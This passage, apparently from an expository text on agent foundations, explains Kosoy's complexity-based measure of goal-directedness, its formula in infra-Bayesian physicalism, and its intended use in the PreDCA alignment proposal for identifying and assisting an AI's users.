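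In Kosoy's measure, random policies are more likely if they have shorter programs. This should give a low score to the ball rolling into a valley, because a very short rule produces the same behaviour. A child should score well even if an adult could do better, because few simple policies would get her what she wants.

If complexity were measured only by description length, a perfect agent's policy could never be much more complex than its goal, because "do whatever maximises U" is a short description of that policy. Kosoy first solved this by also counting the time and memory that a policy needs. She later found that this addition wasn't essential. If the agent's beliefs cover all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, no program can compute the best policy exactly, so the short description doesn't give a program that anyone could run.

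An observer who could predict every step of a program would still give it the same score, so this kind of agency doesn't disappear on close inspection. Demski's complaint about Yudkowsky's baseline also has less force here, because we can apply the test to every program in turn without first identifying the agent. But we still need a baseline distribution over policies and a language for measuring complexity.

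*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a different measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, which adapts a method for inferring goals from behaviour. The measure can use a known utility function but doesn't require one. It also works with a class of possible utility functions, or just a set of variables that the agent might care about.

### Finding agents among programs

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the bridge transform already determines which programs a universe runs. Kosoy and Appel add a test of how well each of these programs pursues a goal. Their formula in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses losses, where lower is better:

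g = −log Pr(L(π) ≤ L(G*))

Here G* is the policy the program follows, and π is a random policy, preferably drawn from a distribution that favours simple ones. To find L(π), we keep only the possibilities in which the program follows π and take the worst expected loss. This version is for a fixed goal, but Kosoy thinks it is easy to extend to unknown goals by subtracting their complexity, as before.

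The calculation counts only what the program does after experiences it really had. Otherwise someone could run a copy with false memories, and that copy's actions would count against the program. Kosoy and Appel also reject counting such actions because an agent can't learn unless it can trust its own memory.

This test depends on giving up a single prior. To compare policies, we suppose that the program does things it doesn't actually do. If a hypothesis already gives exact probabilities for the program's behaviour, most of these suppositions contradict it, and the theory assigns zero loss to a contradiction. Kosoy therefore thinks the comparison is meaningful only if the hypothesis leaves the program's behaviour open.

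In the original theory, the monotonicity principle keeps something whose only goal is to stop a computation, such as a simulation of suffering, from registering as an agent with that goal. In the earlier example, an agent that didn't want a program to run had the same worst case whether the screen showed the program's output or random colours. Every random policy then does as well as the agent's own, so the chance in the formula is 1 and g is 0. The conservative bridge transform in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* makes the two choices differ, so g can be positive for such an agent.

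Kosoy wants to use the test in PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a proposal for AI alignment. An AI system would look for agents that could have prevented its own program from running, work out which of them are its users, infer their utility functions and act on those. Finding these precursors is difficult because supposing that a particular person didn't build the system contradicts any hypothesis under which she certainly did. Kosoy suggests also considering vaguer versions of such a hypothesis that leave her behaviour open.

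The proposal also requires that a high-scoring agent's behaviour reveal what it wants. Kosoy conjectured that any two utility functions that gave an agent a high enough score would recommend nearly the same behaviour. She later said that her formal version of the conjecture was probably false, though another version might work. She is fairly confident that the measure is close to correct, but wants theorems showing that we can infer an agent's goal from it almost unambiguously.
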